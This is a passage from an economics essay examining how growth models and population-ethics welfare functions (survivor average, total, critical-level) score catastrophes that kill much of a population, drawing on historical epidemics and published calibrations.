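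Voigtländer and Voth do not expect modern epidemics to make survivors richer. They point out that war and disease lower incomes in many economies today, and they attribute the difference to skills. Medieval output came mostly from unskilled labor on limited land, where each extra worker added little, whereas modern output depends on educated people, who are costly to replace.

### The 1918 influenza

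The 1918 influenza pandemic struck economies closer to today's. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, use it as their leading example of a disaster that kills people and leaves survivors' consumption almost unchanged. They state that the pandemic killed 4% to 5% of the populations of Europe and the United States and had a minimal effect on output. They give these claims as background to their model and do not test them.

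Their death toll looks too high. For the United States they cite an estimate of 6.5%, but about 675,000 of roughly 103 million Americans died, or 0.65%. A toll this low makes the epidemic a weak test of the prediction. If 0.65% of the population dies, output per survivor in the standard economy should rise by 0.2%. Even with a toll of 4.5%, it should rise by only 1.5%. Ordinary booms and recessions change output by more than either figure, and the epidemic overlapped with the end of the First World War.

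Studies that look for an effect disagree about its direction. Voigtländer and Voth cite work by Elizabeth Brainerd and Mark Siegler, who compared American states and found that those with the most deaths in the 1918 epidemic grew markedly faster afterwards. Faster growth fits the capital arithmetic, but a fraction of a percentage point more capital per survivor cannot explain so large an increase. Jedwab and colleagues also cite evidence that poorer countries and cities had higher death rates in 1918. If poorer places were already catching up with richer ones, the worst-hit states might have grown faster without the epidemic.

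In a 2020 comparison of countries, Robert Barro and colleagues estimated that the 1918 influenza lowered consumption in a typical country by about 8%. If so, survivors at first lost far more from disruption than they could have gained from extra capital, as survivors had in 1348 and 1349. These studies provide little evidence about the effects of losing half a population. The influenza killed a few percent of a population at most, and firms, courts and governments kept working. The main uncertainty is whether they would keep working after a much larger disaster.

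### AIDS in southern Africa

In 2005 the economist Alwyn Young simulated how AIDS would affect future living standards in South Africa. In his simulation, orphans got less schooling, which lowered later incomes, but labor also became scarcer and birth rates fell, which left more land and capital for each person. He concluded that the second effect was larger, so later generations of South Africans would be able to consume more per person.

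The birth rate matters so much because AIDS killed people over decades. A sudden disaster raises capital per survivor all at once, while a slow epidemic acts through the population growth rate n. In the standard economy with the earlier parameters, capital settles at s/(n + g + d) times output. If n falls from 2% to 1%, that ratio rises from 2.7 to 3, and output per person ends up 6% higher for as long as the slower growth lasts. Extra deaths and missing births have the same effect on n. If couples respond by having fewer children, the gain in output per person is larger. If they have more children to replace those they expect to lose, the gain shrinks or disappears.

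Young's simulation relies on AIDS lowering fertility, partly by discouraging unprotected sex and partly by making labor scarce, which raises the wages that women give up to raise children. Other economists dispute that AIDS lowers fertility by much. If they are right, the gain from lower fertility is smaller, and the loss of schooling could outweigh it and leave survivors poorer.

Another objection is that saving may fall. Voigtländer and Voth cite Peter Lorentzen and colleagues, who argue that high death rates in Africa, including deaths from AIDS, reduce growth because people who do not expect to live long have less reason to invest. In the standard economy, if the saving rate falls from 24% to 20%, output per person ends up 9% lower, which would more than cancel the 6% gain from slower population growth.

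The sudden death of half a population would differ from AIDS in both respects. Survivors would inherit the surplus capital immediately, whatever happened to birth rates later. They might also stop saving because they no longer trusted the future, though fear of a single past event would probably fade sooner than fear of a continuing epidemic. Jedwab and colleagues also mention the Rwandan genocide of 1994 as a case where deaths raised incomes per person. The genocide was as sudden as the disasters in the models, but Rwanda was a crowded farming country, so the gain would again come largely from having more land per person.

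### Fewer people, fewer ideas

The calculations so far assume that technology advances at its old pace however many people die. Many growth economists would object, because new technology comes from people. Any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a machine, so a larger population produces more ideas and each person benefits from all of them. Lederman and colleagues cite Jones's 2022 research on this link as one reason shrinking populations have become a policy question.

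In the usual model, the growth rate of technology A depends on the number of researchers R:

growth rate of A = q × R / A^(1/κ)

The constant q sets how productive a researcher is. Dividing by A^(1/κ) means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and the parameter κ (kappa) sets how quickly. Technology can keep growing at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing, and it then grows κ times as fast as that number. If technology grows by 2% a year while the number of researchers grows by 4%, κ is one half. Jones uses the same relation in his paper on AI, noting that growth of 10% a year instead of 2% would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast.

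In the long run, the level of technology is proportional to R^κ, where R is the number of researchers. Suppose half the researchers die along with half of everyone else, and the number of researchers then grows at its old rate. Technology eventually settles at (1/2)^κ times the level it would otherwise have had at each date. The loss is 21% if κ is one third, 29% if it is one half and 50% if it is 1. Growth returns to 2% a year, but the gap closes only if the research workforce recovers.

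The loss builds up slowly because the survivors keep every idea already found. At first, technology grows at 1% a year instead of 2%. After t years, it is [(1 + e^(−mt))/2]^κ times what it would have been without the catastrophe, where m is the yearly growth rate of the number of researchers. The table combines this loss with the surplus capital in the standard economy, using κ = 1/2, m = 4%, and the same saving and depreciation rates as before.

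| Years after half the population dies | Output per survivor, counting surplus capital only | Level of technology | Output per survivor, counting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +26% | 0% | +26% |
| 10 | +16% | −9% | +9% |
| 20 | +10% | −15% | −3% |
| 50 | +2% | −25% | −21% |
| Long run | 0% | −29% | −29% |

All figures are relative to the path the economy would have followed without the deaths. The average survivor is ahead of that path for about 17 years and behind it from then on. With κ at one third, the lead lasts about 18 years and the final loss is 21%. Survivors still grow richer over time in every case, but more slowly than they would have without the deaths.

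This turns the deaths from a gain into a small loss under the average objective. With logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 3%, the path in the table's last column is as bad for the average person as losing about 6% of consumption forever. In Jones's calibration that is about 1% of welfare, compared with a loss of roughly half under the total objective. At a discount rate of 6%, the early gain outweighs the later loss, and the deaths are again a gain under the average objective.

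The historical cases provide little evidence on how much deaths slow technical progress. Voigtländer and Voth put technical progress in early modern Europe at about 0.1% a year. Had the Black Death halved that rate for a century, incomes would have been only about 5% lower at the end, and the gains from extra land were several times larger. The influenza killed too few researchers to matter, and a country such as South Africa can use ideas found elsewhere. In a global disaster, countries could not rely on ideas from elsewhere, because researchers would be dying everywhere.

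Automation could remove this loss. Jones writes that once machines can produce ideas, the limits set by the number and quality of researchers "may no longer hold". Suppose human and machine research add together, as human and machine thinking do in Growiec and Prettner's production function. If machines do half the research when half the people die, total research falls by a quarter, and with κ at one half technology ends up 13% below its old path. If machines do 90%, research falls by 5% and technology by 2.5%. If the machines' share then keeps rising, the gap closes. If machines already do all the research when the people die, the deaths have no effect on technology.

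This depends on whether machines can replace researchers in every step. If people still had to run trials, build prototypes or choose which problems to study, losing half the researchers would delay the rest of the work. Technology could then fall nearly as far behind as in the table, even if machines did most of the research.

Full automation would therefore prevent the loss of ideas and make the gain from surplus capital permanent. People did nearly all the work and all the research in the 1340s, 1918 and the AIDS years, so survivors' disappointing outcomes in those cases are much better evidence about an economy like today's than about a fully automated one. Egypt's maintenance problem would apply to a fully automated economy only if the machines still needed people to keep them running.

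## Where utility is set to zero, and how total welfare can also reward deaths

The total objective multiplies average utility by the number of people alive, so an extra life adds to total welfare only if the utility of being alive is above zero. If that utility is negative, every extra person lowers total welfare and every death raises it, so using the total objective does not always prevent mass death from counting as a gain.

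Negative utility is easy to produce by accident. Many macroeconomic models use c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) without the constant ū that Jones adds. With γ = 2, this becomes

u(c) = −1/c

If consumption per person and population both start at 1, total welfare is −1. If half the people then die and the survivors consume as before, total welfare rises to −0.5. If everyone dies, it rises to zero, the highest value it can reach. Deaths raise total welfare in this way for every γ above 1, the range most macroeconomists prefer.

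When γ = 1, utility is log c, and its sign depends on the unit in which consumption is measured. An American who consumes $40,000 a year has a utility of 10.6 if the unit is a dollar and −3.2 if it is a million dollars, so this person's death would lower total welfare with the first unit and raise it with the second.

Economists usually leave out the constant in the utility function because it makes no difference to their question. Hall and Jones observe in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007) that most applied economics needs only marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more consumption. If every future has the same population, the constant adds the same amount to welfare in each, so it can't change their ranking. When populations differ, it still can't change the ranking by average welfare, as long as someone survives in each future, but it can reverse the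 ranking by total welfare.

### Counting the dead as very poor

Martin and Pindyck encountered this problem in their study of pandemics. Their welfare function multiplies population by c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), with γ above 1. In the 2019 draft, they acknowledge that total welfare is then negative, so a catastrophe that shrinks the population might appear to raise it. They address this by keeping the dead in the sum and giving them a utility far below that of the living.

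Martin and Pindyck use the value of a statistical life to work out how low to set the zero point for utility. This value is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of dying. If 1,000 workers each demand $10,000 to accept an extra one-in-a-thousand risk of death, together they receive $10 million for one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Martin and Pindyck report estimates from 3 to 10 times a person's lifetime consumption, and they use 7.

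Let w be lifetime consumption, u(w) the utility of a living person and D(w) the utility the planner assigns to a dead one. Someone who faces a slightly higher risk of death loses u(w) − D(w) for each unit of risk, and an extra dollar is worth u′(w) to them. The value of a statistical life is the ratio of the two. Setting it equal to s times lifetime consumption gives

D(w) = u(w) − s × w × u′(w)

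With γ = 2, s = 7 and w = 1, D is −1 − 7 = −8. A living person would have a utility of −8 if their consumption fell to one eighth, so a death counts as much as an 88% cut in one person's consumption. For other values of γ, the equivalent consumption level is a fraction ε (epsilon) of the original:

ε = [1 + s(γ − 1)]^(1/(1−γ))

In the halving example, total welfare now falls from −1 to −4.5, because the living half contributes 0.5 × (−1) and the dead half contributes 0.5 × (−8). A 78% cut in everyone's consumption would lower it by the same amount. For a pandemic that kills 5% of people, the equivalent cut is 26%.

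A simpler approach would set the utility of the dead to zero and leave the living at −1. Martin and Pindyck reject this with an example of a person who consumes one unit in each of two periods. If consumption in the second period drops by 75%, that period's utility falls from −1 to −4. Most people would still prefer that drop to dying, so death must cost more than 3 units of utility. With the dead at zero, death would instead count as a gain of 1.

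In the dynamic version of the model, pandemics arrive at random and kill 4% of the population on average, and separate economic slumps cut everyone's consumption. With γ = 3, utility discounted at 5% a year and a pandemic every 50 years on average, society would permanently give up about 10% of its consumption to eliminate pandemics. If pandemics came every 25 years on average, it would give up about 18%. The threat of slumps accounts for over a third of each figure, because losses do more harm when the world might also become poorer. Without that threat, society would give up 5% to 10% of its consumption for most values of γ, or around $1 trillion a year for the United States in 2018.

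Without the repair, the dead drop out of the sum, and the planner in the same model's 50-year case would instead give up about 0.8% of consumption to keep the pandemics. Under the average objective, willingness to pay is zero because the model assumes that survivors consume as before.

Cutting s from 7 to 3 roughly halves the 10% figure. Martin and Pindyck point out that s = 7 implies that the lives of the whole American population are worth about $3,000 trillion, almost four times the present value of the country's output over the next 40 years. They conclude that adding up what individuals pay to avoid small risks overstates what a society would pay to avoid mass death. Even with s at 2 or 3, willingness to pay is still 4% to 9% of consumption.

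In the 2019 draft, a death lowers welfare, but oddly so does a birth, because each new person adds a utility of −1. Martin and Pindyck accept this and compare it to environmentalists' worries about congestion. In a July 2020 revision, they say instead that adding a large enough constant would make utility positive, so births would raise welfare. They argue that no observable behavior determines this constant, so the model can't be used to judge whether faster population growth is good. Their willingness-to-pay figures don't depend on the constant. Everyone who would have been alive without the pandemics is counted, either as living or as dead, so the constant is added the same number of times whether or not society prevents the pandemics.

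### Adding a constant

The second repair adds a constant to the utility of everyone alive and leaves the dead at zero. Hall and Jones needed it because their model multiplies a person's yearly utility by life expectancy, which creates the same difficulty as multiplying by population. For example, a person with a utility of −1 a year would be better off with a shorter life. Hall and Jones credit the economist Sherwin Rosen with showing in 1988 that the level of utility matters a great deal in such models. They write that when γ is above 1, the constant must be large enough to keep utility positive over the relevant range of consumption.

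Data on the value of life determine how large the constant should be. The value of a year of life, as a multiple of a year's consumption, is

v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = ū c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1)

The second expression holds for any γ other than 1. When γ = 1, the value is ū + log c. Jones gets his $250,000 for a year of life by dividing a value of a statistical life of around $10 million by the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left. With v = 6 at today's consumption, the formula becomes 6 = ū − 1/(γ−1), so ū is 7 when γ = 2 and 6.5 when γ = 3. When γ = 1, ū is 6.

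These calibrations rely on the same evidence as Martin and Pindyck's s, but they compare the value of a year of life with a year's consumption, whereas s compares the value of a whole life with lifetime consumption. At today's consumption, the two repairs are equivalent. With γ = 2, adding a constant of 8 gives the living a utility of 7 and the dead zero. The other repair gives the living −1 and the dead −8, which is the same gap.

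Martin and Pindyck hold the value of a life at seven times consumption at every income level. In Jones's version with γ = 2, the multiple is 7c − 1, so it rises as people grow richer. If consumption grew tenfold from c = 1, a year of life would be worth 69 years of consumption.

Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025), in *Population and Welfare*, use the constant to measure how fast total welfare has grown since 1960. They calibrate v separately: they divide the $7.4 million that the US Environmental Protection Agency assigned to a statistical life in 2006 by 40 years and by consumption of $38,000, which gives 4.87. The growth rate of total welfare, in units of consumption, is then the growth rate of consumption per person plus v times the growth rate of population. On this measure, total American welfare grew 6.5% a year between 1960 and 2019, while consumption per person grew 2.2% a year.

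Adhami and colleagues assume that a person who would need 5% more consumption to accept a 1% shorter life would need the same to accept a 1% chance of never having been born, although the evidence concerns people who are already alive and want to avoid dying. This assumption also matters for catastrophes, because the people missing after a partial loss are at first the dead, but within a century nearly all of them are descendants who were never born. The total objective counts both alike unless the planner sets a critical level, a utility above zero that a new person must reach before their birth counts as an improvement.

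### The halved population, scored

The constant makes it possible to score the disaster that kills half the population and spares the capital. Output per survivor rises 26% in the standard economy and doubles in the fully automated one. Suppose consumption rises in proportion and the gain lasts. With γ = 2, utility per survivor is −1/1.26 = −0.79 in the standard economy and −1/2 = −0.5 in the automated one. Adding the constant of 7 gives 6.21 and 6.5.

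| Welfare with γ = 2 | Before | Half die, standard economy | Half die, automated economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, no constant | −1 | −0.79 | −0.5 |
| Total, no constant | −1 | −0.40 | −0.25 |
| Average, constant of 7 | 6 | 6.21 (+3%) | 6.5 (+8%) |
| Total, constant of 7 | 6 | 3.10 (−48%) | 3.25 (−46%) |

Without the constant, total welfare rises by more than average welfare, because the planner counts both the survivors' extra consumption and the disappearance of people with negative utility as gains. With the constant, total welfare falls by almost half. Average welfare rises in every case, and the 3% gain in the standard economy is an upper limit because the extra consumption there fades within decades.

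Other values of γ barely change the result. With γ = 1, average welfare rises by 4% in the standard economy and 12% in the automated one, and total welfare falls by 48% and 44%. With γ = 3, average welfare rises by 3% and 6%, and total welfare falls by 48% and 47%.

Martin and Pindyck's formula would need to be changed for this example. It gives the dead the utility of someone who consumes an eighth of what the living consume, so when the survivors become richer, the utility of the dead rises too. With γ = 2, a 4.5-fold rise in survivors' consumption would offset the welfare loss from the death of half the population. Fixing the utility of the dead at its level before the disaster would remove this problem, which doesn't arise in Martin and Pindyck's own results because they assume that survivors' consumption stays the same.

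### How many deaths extra consumption can offset

If a catastrophe kills a share ψ of the population, total welfare stays the same only if utility per survivor rises by a factor of 1/(1 − ψ). With γ = 2, utility per survivor starts at 6 and stays below 7 however much the survivors consume, so it can rise by a factor of at most 7/6. Higher consumption can therefore offset the deaths only if ψ is less than 1/7, or about 14%.

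Replacing 6 with v and 7 with v + 1/(γ−1) gives the limit for any γ above 1:

largest share = 1 / (1 + (γ−1) × v)

The same factor appears in Jones's formula for how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for infinite consumption. In both calculations, it measures how much of the highest possible utility people lack today.

With γ = 1, utility has no upper bound. If half the population dies, utility per survivor, 6 + log c, must double from 6 to 12 to keep total welfare unchanged, so log c must reach 6 and consumption must rise 403-fold. If 90% die, log c must reach 54, and consumption must rise by a factor of more than 10^23. An automated economy whose output grew by 30% a year would grow 403-fold in about 23 years. But that growth offsets the deaths only if it could not have happened without them. The deaths of half the population would by themselves only double consumption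 per survivor.

The results depend on v, and estimates of the value of a statistical life vary widely. Martin and Pindyck cite a study of soldiers' decisions to re-enlist that implies $3 million to $4 million, or v of about 2. Studies of car airbags and of married couples' jobs imply $9 million to $13 million.

| Value of a year of life (v) | Largest share that infinite consumption can offset, γ = 2 | Largest share, γ = 3 | Rise in consumption that offsets the death of half, γ = 1 |
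|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 20% | 7-fold |
| 3 | 25% | 14% | 20-fold |
| 4.87 | 17% | 9% | 130-fold |
| 6 | 14% | 8% | 403-fold |
| 10 | 9% | 5% | 22,000-fold |

Even using the soldiers' value of life, no increase in consumption can offset the death of half the population if γ is 2 or more. If γ is 1, the increase needed ranges from what a century of ordinary growth would produce to one without precedent.

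All these estimates come from people facing small risks, but a disaster that kills half of humanity is a very large one. Martin and Pindyck's 2020 revision cites a study by Julien Hugonnier and colleagues, who estimate the value of a statistical life at about $8.4 million but the amount a person would pay to avoid certain death at only $447,000. The utility function also predicts a large gap between these figures, so the gap doesn't mean that v should be 20 times smaller. With γ = 2 and a constant of 7, a person values a year of life at six times consumption when the risk is small, but would give up at most six sevenths of their consumption to stay alive, because living on less than the remaining seventh would be worse than death. This implies a sevenfold gap, which is smaller than the one Hugonnier and colleagues found.

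### The zero point for poorer people

Jones's constant makes utility positive for the average American, but not for everyone. With γ = 2, utility reaches zero when consumption is one seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. When people who consume less than that die, total welfare rises, as it did without the constant.

A death can raise total welfare even when the person's utility is positive. Suppose one person dies in a fully automated economy, where total output doesn't change. Total welfare loses that person's utility, u(c), but the survivors share what the person would have consumed, which adds c × u′(c). The death raises total welfare if c × u′(c) is larger than u(c), which happens whenever v is below 1. In the standard economy, the death also removes most of that person's share of output, so the threshold for v is one third.

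| Curvature | Consumption at which utility is zero | Consumption below which a death raises total welfare in an automated economy |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | $99 a year | $270 a year |
| γ = 2 | $5,700 a year | $11,400 a year |
| γ = 3 | $11,100 a year | $19,200 a year |

In an automated economy where everyone consumes $8,000 a year, a fifth of the American average, each person's utility with γ = 2 is 7 − 5 = 2. If half of them die and the rest consume $16,000, utility per survivor rises to 4.5 and total welfare rises from 2 to 2.25, which is half of 4.5. The planner therefore counts the death of half the population as an improvement, even though it values lives and rates everyone's life as worth living.

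Adhami and colleagues use log utility, under which v is 5 in the United States, just under 2 in Ethiopia and 2.7 on average across 101 countries. That average corresponds to consumption of about 11% of the American level in 2006. With γ = 2 and the same American data, utility is zero at 17% of that level, so people in a typical country in their sample would have negative utility.

No single value of ū can fix this if γ = 2. For v to be 2 in Ethiopia, ū must be about 55, and a year of life in the United States would then be worth more than 50 years of consumption, or around $2 million. The figure of 2 for Ethiopia is an extrapolation, because Adhami and colleagues found little reliable evidence from poor countries. They note that it is broadly consistent with the World Health Organization's rule of thumb, which values a year of healthy life at one to three times income per person.

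A negative value of life more likely reflects a flaw in the utility function than lives that are not worth living. Jones mentions Rosen's argument that v should never fall below 1, because anyone would give up a year's consumption to have the year in which to enjoy it. Evidence on how the value of life varies with income also counts against high curvature. In these models, a 1% rise in consumption raises the value of a year of life by (γ + 1/v)%, or 2.2% with γ = 2 and v = 6. Martin and Pindyck cite estimates of 0.5% to 0.6%, and note that the economist Louis Kaplow showed such low figures to be inconsistent with γ above 1.

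Taking those estimates at face value would also remove the one-seventh limit. If the value of a year of life is six times consumption today and rises by 0.55% for each 1% rise in consumption, a tenfold rise in survivors' consumption would offset the death of half the population. This relationship can't hold for very large gains, because beyond about 14 times today's consumption each extra dollar would be worth more than the last. People's choices about saving and financial risk point to γ above 1, which implies that no increase in consumption could make up for losing half of humanity. The prices they put on their own safety point to γ below 1, which implies that a large enough increase could.

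## Whose welfare is averaged: survivors, the people alive before, or everyone who ever lives

When a disaster kills people, "welfare per person" becomes ambiguous because the planner has to choose whom to average over. The average objective in a growth model divides by the number of people alive at each date, so after a partial loss it becomes a survivor average that leaves out the dead. A planner could instead use a starting-population average, which includes everyone alive just before the disaster and scores the dead at zero. Or the planner could average lifetime welfare over everyone who ever lives, so that a person killed at 40 counts as someone with a short life.

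### One disaster, three averages

Suppose 100 people are all 40 years old, expect to live to 80 and have a utility of 6 a year, the American level in Jones's calibration. A disaster kills 50 of them. In a fully automated economy each survivor's consumption doubles, and with γ = 2 utility per survivor rises to 6.5 a year.

| Average | No disaster | Half die | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors, utility per year | 6 | 6.5 | +8% |
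| Starting population, utility per year | 6 | 3.25 | −46% |
| Lifetime welfare of the 100 people | 480 | 370 | −23% |

The starting-population average is total welfare divided by 100, the number of people alive before the disaster. If a share ψ dies and the survivors consume c, this average equals (1 − ψ) × u(c). Because the disaster cannot change the divisor, the average ranks losses among existing people exactly as total welfare does. Martin and Pindyck's study of pandemics likewise keeps the dead in the sum. The starting-population average differs from the total only in leaving out children born later.

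The lifetime average falls by less because the dead still had their first 40 years, but it can rise once later generations are included. Suppose ten more generations of 100 people would each live 80 years at a utility of 6. If the disaster halves each generation and raises its members' utility to 6.5, average lifetime welfare rises from 480 to 495, because the people who gain are numerous enough to offset the losses of the 50 who died young.

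Including past people in the average reverses the result again. People who have already died outnumber the living by more than ten to one, and most of them were poor. If 1,000 past people had a lifetime welfare of 100 each, the disaster lowers the average over everyone who ever lives from 299 to 248. The average falls because the disaster prevents lives that would have been far better than the historical average.

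*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) proves a general version of this. If enough people exist whom a choice does not affect, the average over everyone ranks the options as if each extra life contributed its own welfare minus the average welfare of those unaffected people. A planner who set out to maximize only the average will then also care how many people live. The verdict on the disaster is sensible, but it depends on how well people lived thousands of years ago. Philosophers call this problem the Egyptology objection, after Derek Parfit's remark that research on ancient Egypt cannot be relevant to whether someone should have a child.

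### What a person facing the risk would choose

Economists often justify a welfare function by showing that it respects what individuals want for themselves. The survivor average fails this test. Someone who has a chance ψ of dying, and who will consume c′ if they live, has an expected utility of

(1 − ψ) × u(c′) + ψ × 0

which is the starting-population average. A self-interested person accepts the gamble only if u(c′) is at least u(c)/(1 − ψ), and the total objective sets the same condition for the whole population. In the example, the gamble offers an expected utility of 3.25 in place of a certain 6, and the person refuses.

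The survivor average leaves out the factor (1 − ψ), so it describes the interests of someone who already knows that they will live. It is a reasonable way to judge whether the English were better off in 1450 than in 1340, but not whether they should have wanted the plague.

Whether a self-interested person would reject a catastrophe that raises survivors' consumption depends on the utility function. At $8,000 a year with γ = 2, where halving the population raises total welfare, a self-interested person would also accept an even chance of death in return for doubled consumption. Few people would take that bet, which is another reason to distrust that utility function at low incomes.

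The theory of Lederman and colleagues includes a weak form of respect for individual prospects. If each person has the same chance of existing under two policies, and some people's prospects for lifetime welfare are better under one while nobody else's change, that policy is better. When a disaster kills half the population and leaves the survivors' consumption unchanged, each of the 100 people exchanges a certain lifetime welfare of 480 for an even chance of 480 or 240. The disaster makes everyone's prospects worse, so it is worse by this principle, but the survivor average stays at 6.

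### The principles that averaging breaks

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, makes a more formal case against averaging. He argues that anyone analyzing disasters must state how they treat changes in population, and finds that the average-welfare objective violates three principles for evaluating such changes.

Utility independence means that people whose welfare is the same in two futures should not affect which future is better. Suppose a disaster kills Ben, who has a utility of 7, and raises Cara's utility from 4 to 5, while Ann is equally well off either way. If Ann's utility is 10, average utility rises from 7 to 7.5. If it is 6, average utility falls from 5.67 to 5.5. Under the average objective, whether the disaster is an improvement therefore depends on Ann's utility, even though the disaster doesn't affect her. Total utility falls by 6 in both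 cases.

Existence independence also requires that the ranking not depend on whether such unaffected people exist. When Ben dies, the average falls from 5.5 to 5 if Ann never existed but rises if she exists at 10, so ranking by the average violates this condition.

If utility is zero for a life that is just worth living, the negative expansion principle requires social welfare to fall when someone with negative utility is added and everyone else stays the same. The average objective can violate this principle. If two people each have a utility of −8 and a third joins them at −2, the average rises to −6. Such cases can arise in growth models because utility is often negative unless a constant is added to the utility function.

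Averaging can also go wrong when existing people are doing well. In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) consider ten people with a welfare of 10 each. Adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9, while adding two people at 1 lowers it to 8.5. Judged by the average, it is better to create one life not worth living than two lives worth living. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion.

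These objections depend largely on the independence principles, which a reader could dispute. Someone who cares about inequality may think that the welfare of neighbors does affect the value of a change. Tarsney and colleagues accept that this position is coherent for people who trade with one another or share a political community. They reply that an average over everyone alive also includes strangers with no such connection. For example, an ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would have had to consider the prosperity of Egypt, which she could not have known existed.

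Lederman and colleagues give a different argument for existence independence, based on individual prospects. Suppose one person will certainly exist, with a welfare of 10, and a coin toss decides whether each of two others exists, with a welfare of 4. Under the first plan, heads creates both of them and tails creates neither. Under the second, heads creates one and tails creates the other. Each person has the same chance of existing and the same welfare under both plans, so nobody has a reason to prefer either. Yet expected average welfare is 8 under the first plan and 7 under the second, while expected total welfare is 14 under both. They prove that, given standard assumptions about risk, a planner who treats such plans as equally good must satisfy existence independence.

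The same numbers work if the coin decides who dies. A planner who uses the survivor average prefers a coin toss that either kills or spares both people at 4 to the certainty that exactly one of them will die, although each person faces the same risk in both cases.

### The repugnant conclusion

The total objective satisfies all three principles, but it leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. It ranks any population of very happy people below a large enough population in which everyone's life is barely worth living.

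In Jones's calibration, eight billion people, each with a utility of 6, have a total utility of 48 billion, and so do 480 billion people, each with a utility of 0.1. With γ = 2, people in the larger population would each consume about $5,800 a year, barely more than the $5,700 at which utility is zero. Adding one more person at that level would make the larger population better by total utility.

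Limited resources make the conclusion less extreme in practice. Suppose a fully automated economy produces the same total output however many people there are, and consumption starts at the American average. With γ = 2, total utility is highest when the population is 3.5 times as large and each person consumes two sevenths as much, or $11,400. Total welfare roughly doubles, but utility per person falls from 6 to 3.5, and many people would still reject that trade-off.

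Rejecting the repugnant conclusion does not commit anyone to averaging welfare over survivors only. That conclusion is about whether to create more people. Someone can see no value in creating another 20 billion people and still think it terrible to kill four billion who are already alive.

### The critical level

A third welfare function, which the philosopher John Broome advocates, keeps the sum but raises the bar for an extra life. The critical level ℓ is the utility at which one more person leaves social welfare unchanged. It is zero under the total objective. Under the average objective it is average utility itself, which is why the death of an average person costs nothing if the survivors' consumption stays the same. Millner recommends setting it at a fixed positive number:

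W(critical) = N × (Ū − ℓ)

Here Ū is average utility. This function satisfies the two independence principles and the negative expansion principle, and it avoids the repugnant conclusion because people with utility below ℓ lower the total.

It also makes deaths cheaper. When someone with utility u dies, the planner records a loss of u − ℓ. If a share ψ of the population dies and the survivors' consumption changes from c to c′, the loss per starting person is

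u(c) − (1 − ψ) × u(c′) − ψ × ℓ

The table applies this to γ = 2 and a starting utility of 6.

| Critical level ℓ | Loss when half die in an automated economy | Largest share of deaths that infinite consumption can offset | Consumption below which a death is a gain, even if survivors get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.75 | 14% | $5,700 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 17% | $6,700 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 25% | $10,000 |
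| 5 | 0.25 | 50% | $20,000 |
| 5.5 | 0 | 67% | $26,700 |

At any critical level above 5.5, the planner counts the death of half the population as a gain, just as under the survivor average. At lower levels, the deaths of poorer people still count as gains. Even with log utility, which assigns them higher utility, a critical level of 3 would make deaths in a typical country count as gains, since Adhami and colleagues put average utility across 101 countries at about 2.7.

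Millner accepts that ℓ is an ethical judgment that a society should settle by public debate. If ℓ is too low, the repugnant conclusion nearly returns, and if it is too high, few lives are worth adding. He also concedes that the function can rank a population in which every life is bad above one in which every life is good. With ℓ = 1, one person at −1 scores −2 and so ranks above 100 people at 0.5, who score −50. Millner considers this an acceptable drawback, but Tarsney and Thomas suggest it is arguably worse than the repugnant conclusion. With the same ℓ, one person at −100 would rank above 203 people at 0.5.

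Some economists use a range of critical levels instead of a single one. One future is then better than another only if it is better at every level in the range. With a range from 0 to 5, the death of half the population in the automated economy is worse than no disaster. With a range from 0 to 6, the planner cannot rank the two. Lederman and colleagues show that such gaps in the ranking disappear if one adds the principle that one gamble cannot be better than another when none of its possible outcomes is at least as good as any outcome of the other.

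### Killing people and creating fewer people

A growth model has one variable for population, N, so when N falls by a tenth, the welfare function gives the same result whether those people died or were never born. But a death takes years from someone who wanted them, and what people pay for safety gives at least a rough measure of that loss. A birth that never happens leaves nobody worse off in that way, and how bad it is depends on a contested view about the value of extra lives.

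Whether a death raises or lowers welfare can depend on whether the planner applies the critical level every year or once per life. Suppose a 40-year-old would live another 40 years with a utility of 2 a year, and ℓ is 3. A planner who subtracts ℓ from utility every year counts each lost year as a gain of 1, so the death raises welfare by 40. A planner who applies a critical level once to each whole life, as Lederman and colleagues do, subtracts the same amount whether the person dies at 40 or at 80, so the death lowers welfare by 80. The smaller welfare losses from deaths in the table therefore come from the yearly version. The lifetime version reduces the loss from missing births but not the loss from killing existing people.

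The total objective counts both the loss to the people killed and the loss of people never born. Suppose a disaster strikes today, each person killed would have lived another 40 years, and the population stays smaller for good. With ρ = 3% and n = 1%, about 47% of the welfare loss falls on the people killed and the rest on people never born. With ρ = 1.5% and the same n, the share that falls on the people killed drops to about 15%. A planner who gave no weight to extra births would count only that share of the loss.

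A planner may want to count existing people individually and judge later generations only by their average welfare. In the automated economy, existing people lose 2.75 units of utility each year for 40 years if half the population is killed. Later generations gain 0.5 a year forever because fewer people share the output. At a discount rate of 3%, the loss is about 13 times the gain. Below about 0.4%, the gain is larger, and the planner again approves of the deaths. This is a difficulty for the compromise because several prominent economists and philosophers favor discount rates close to zero.

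### The case for averaging

Averages are popular in economics partly because they are the right way to compare living standards. To find out whether people in Norway live better than people in India, an economist should divide consumption by population, since total consumption would give the wrong answer. If population follows the same path in every future, the average objective also ranks policies sensibly with the right discount rate.

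Even as a measure of living standards, a survivor average misleads when the change being assessed includes deaths. In *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, Kanbur and Mukherjee (2007) call it a "glaring paradox" that all the common measures of poverty improve when a poor person dies of poverty. If 20 of 100 people are poor and five of the poor die, the poverty rate falls from 20% to 15.8%. They propose measures that correct for this.

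Grill (2023) defends averaging as an ethical view in *The Sum of Averages*. He argues that a large total may only mean that a population is big, while a high average means that many of its members live very well. He thinks many people care that humanity continues and that future generations live good lives, but not how many people there are. To capture this, he averages welfare within each period and adds up the averages over time. A longer future of good lives is then better than a shorter one, but having more people in each period is no improvement if the average stays the same.

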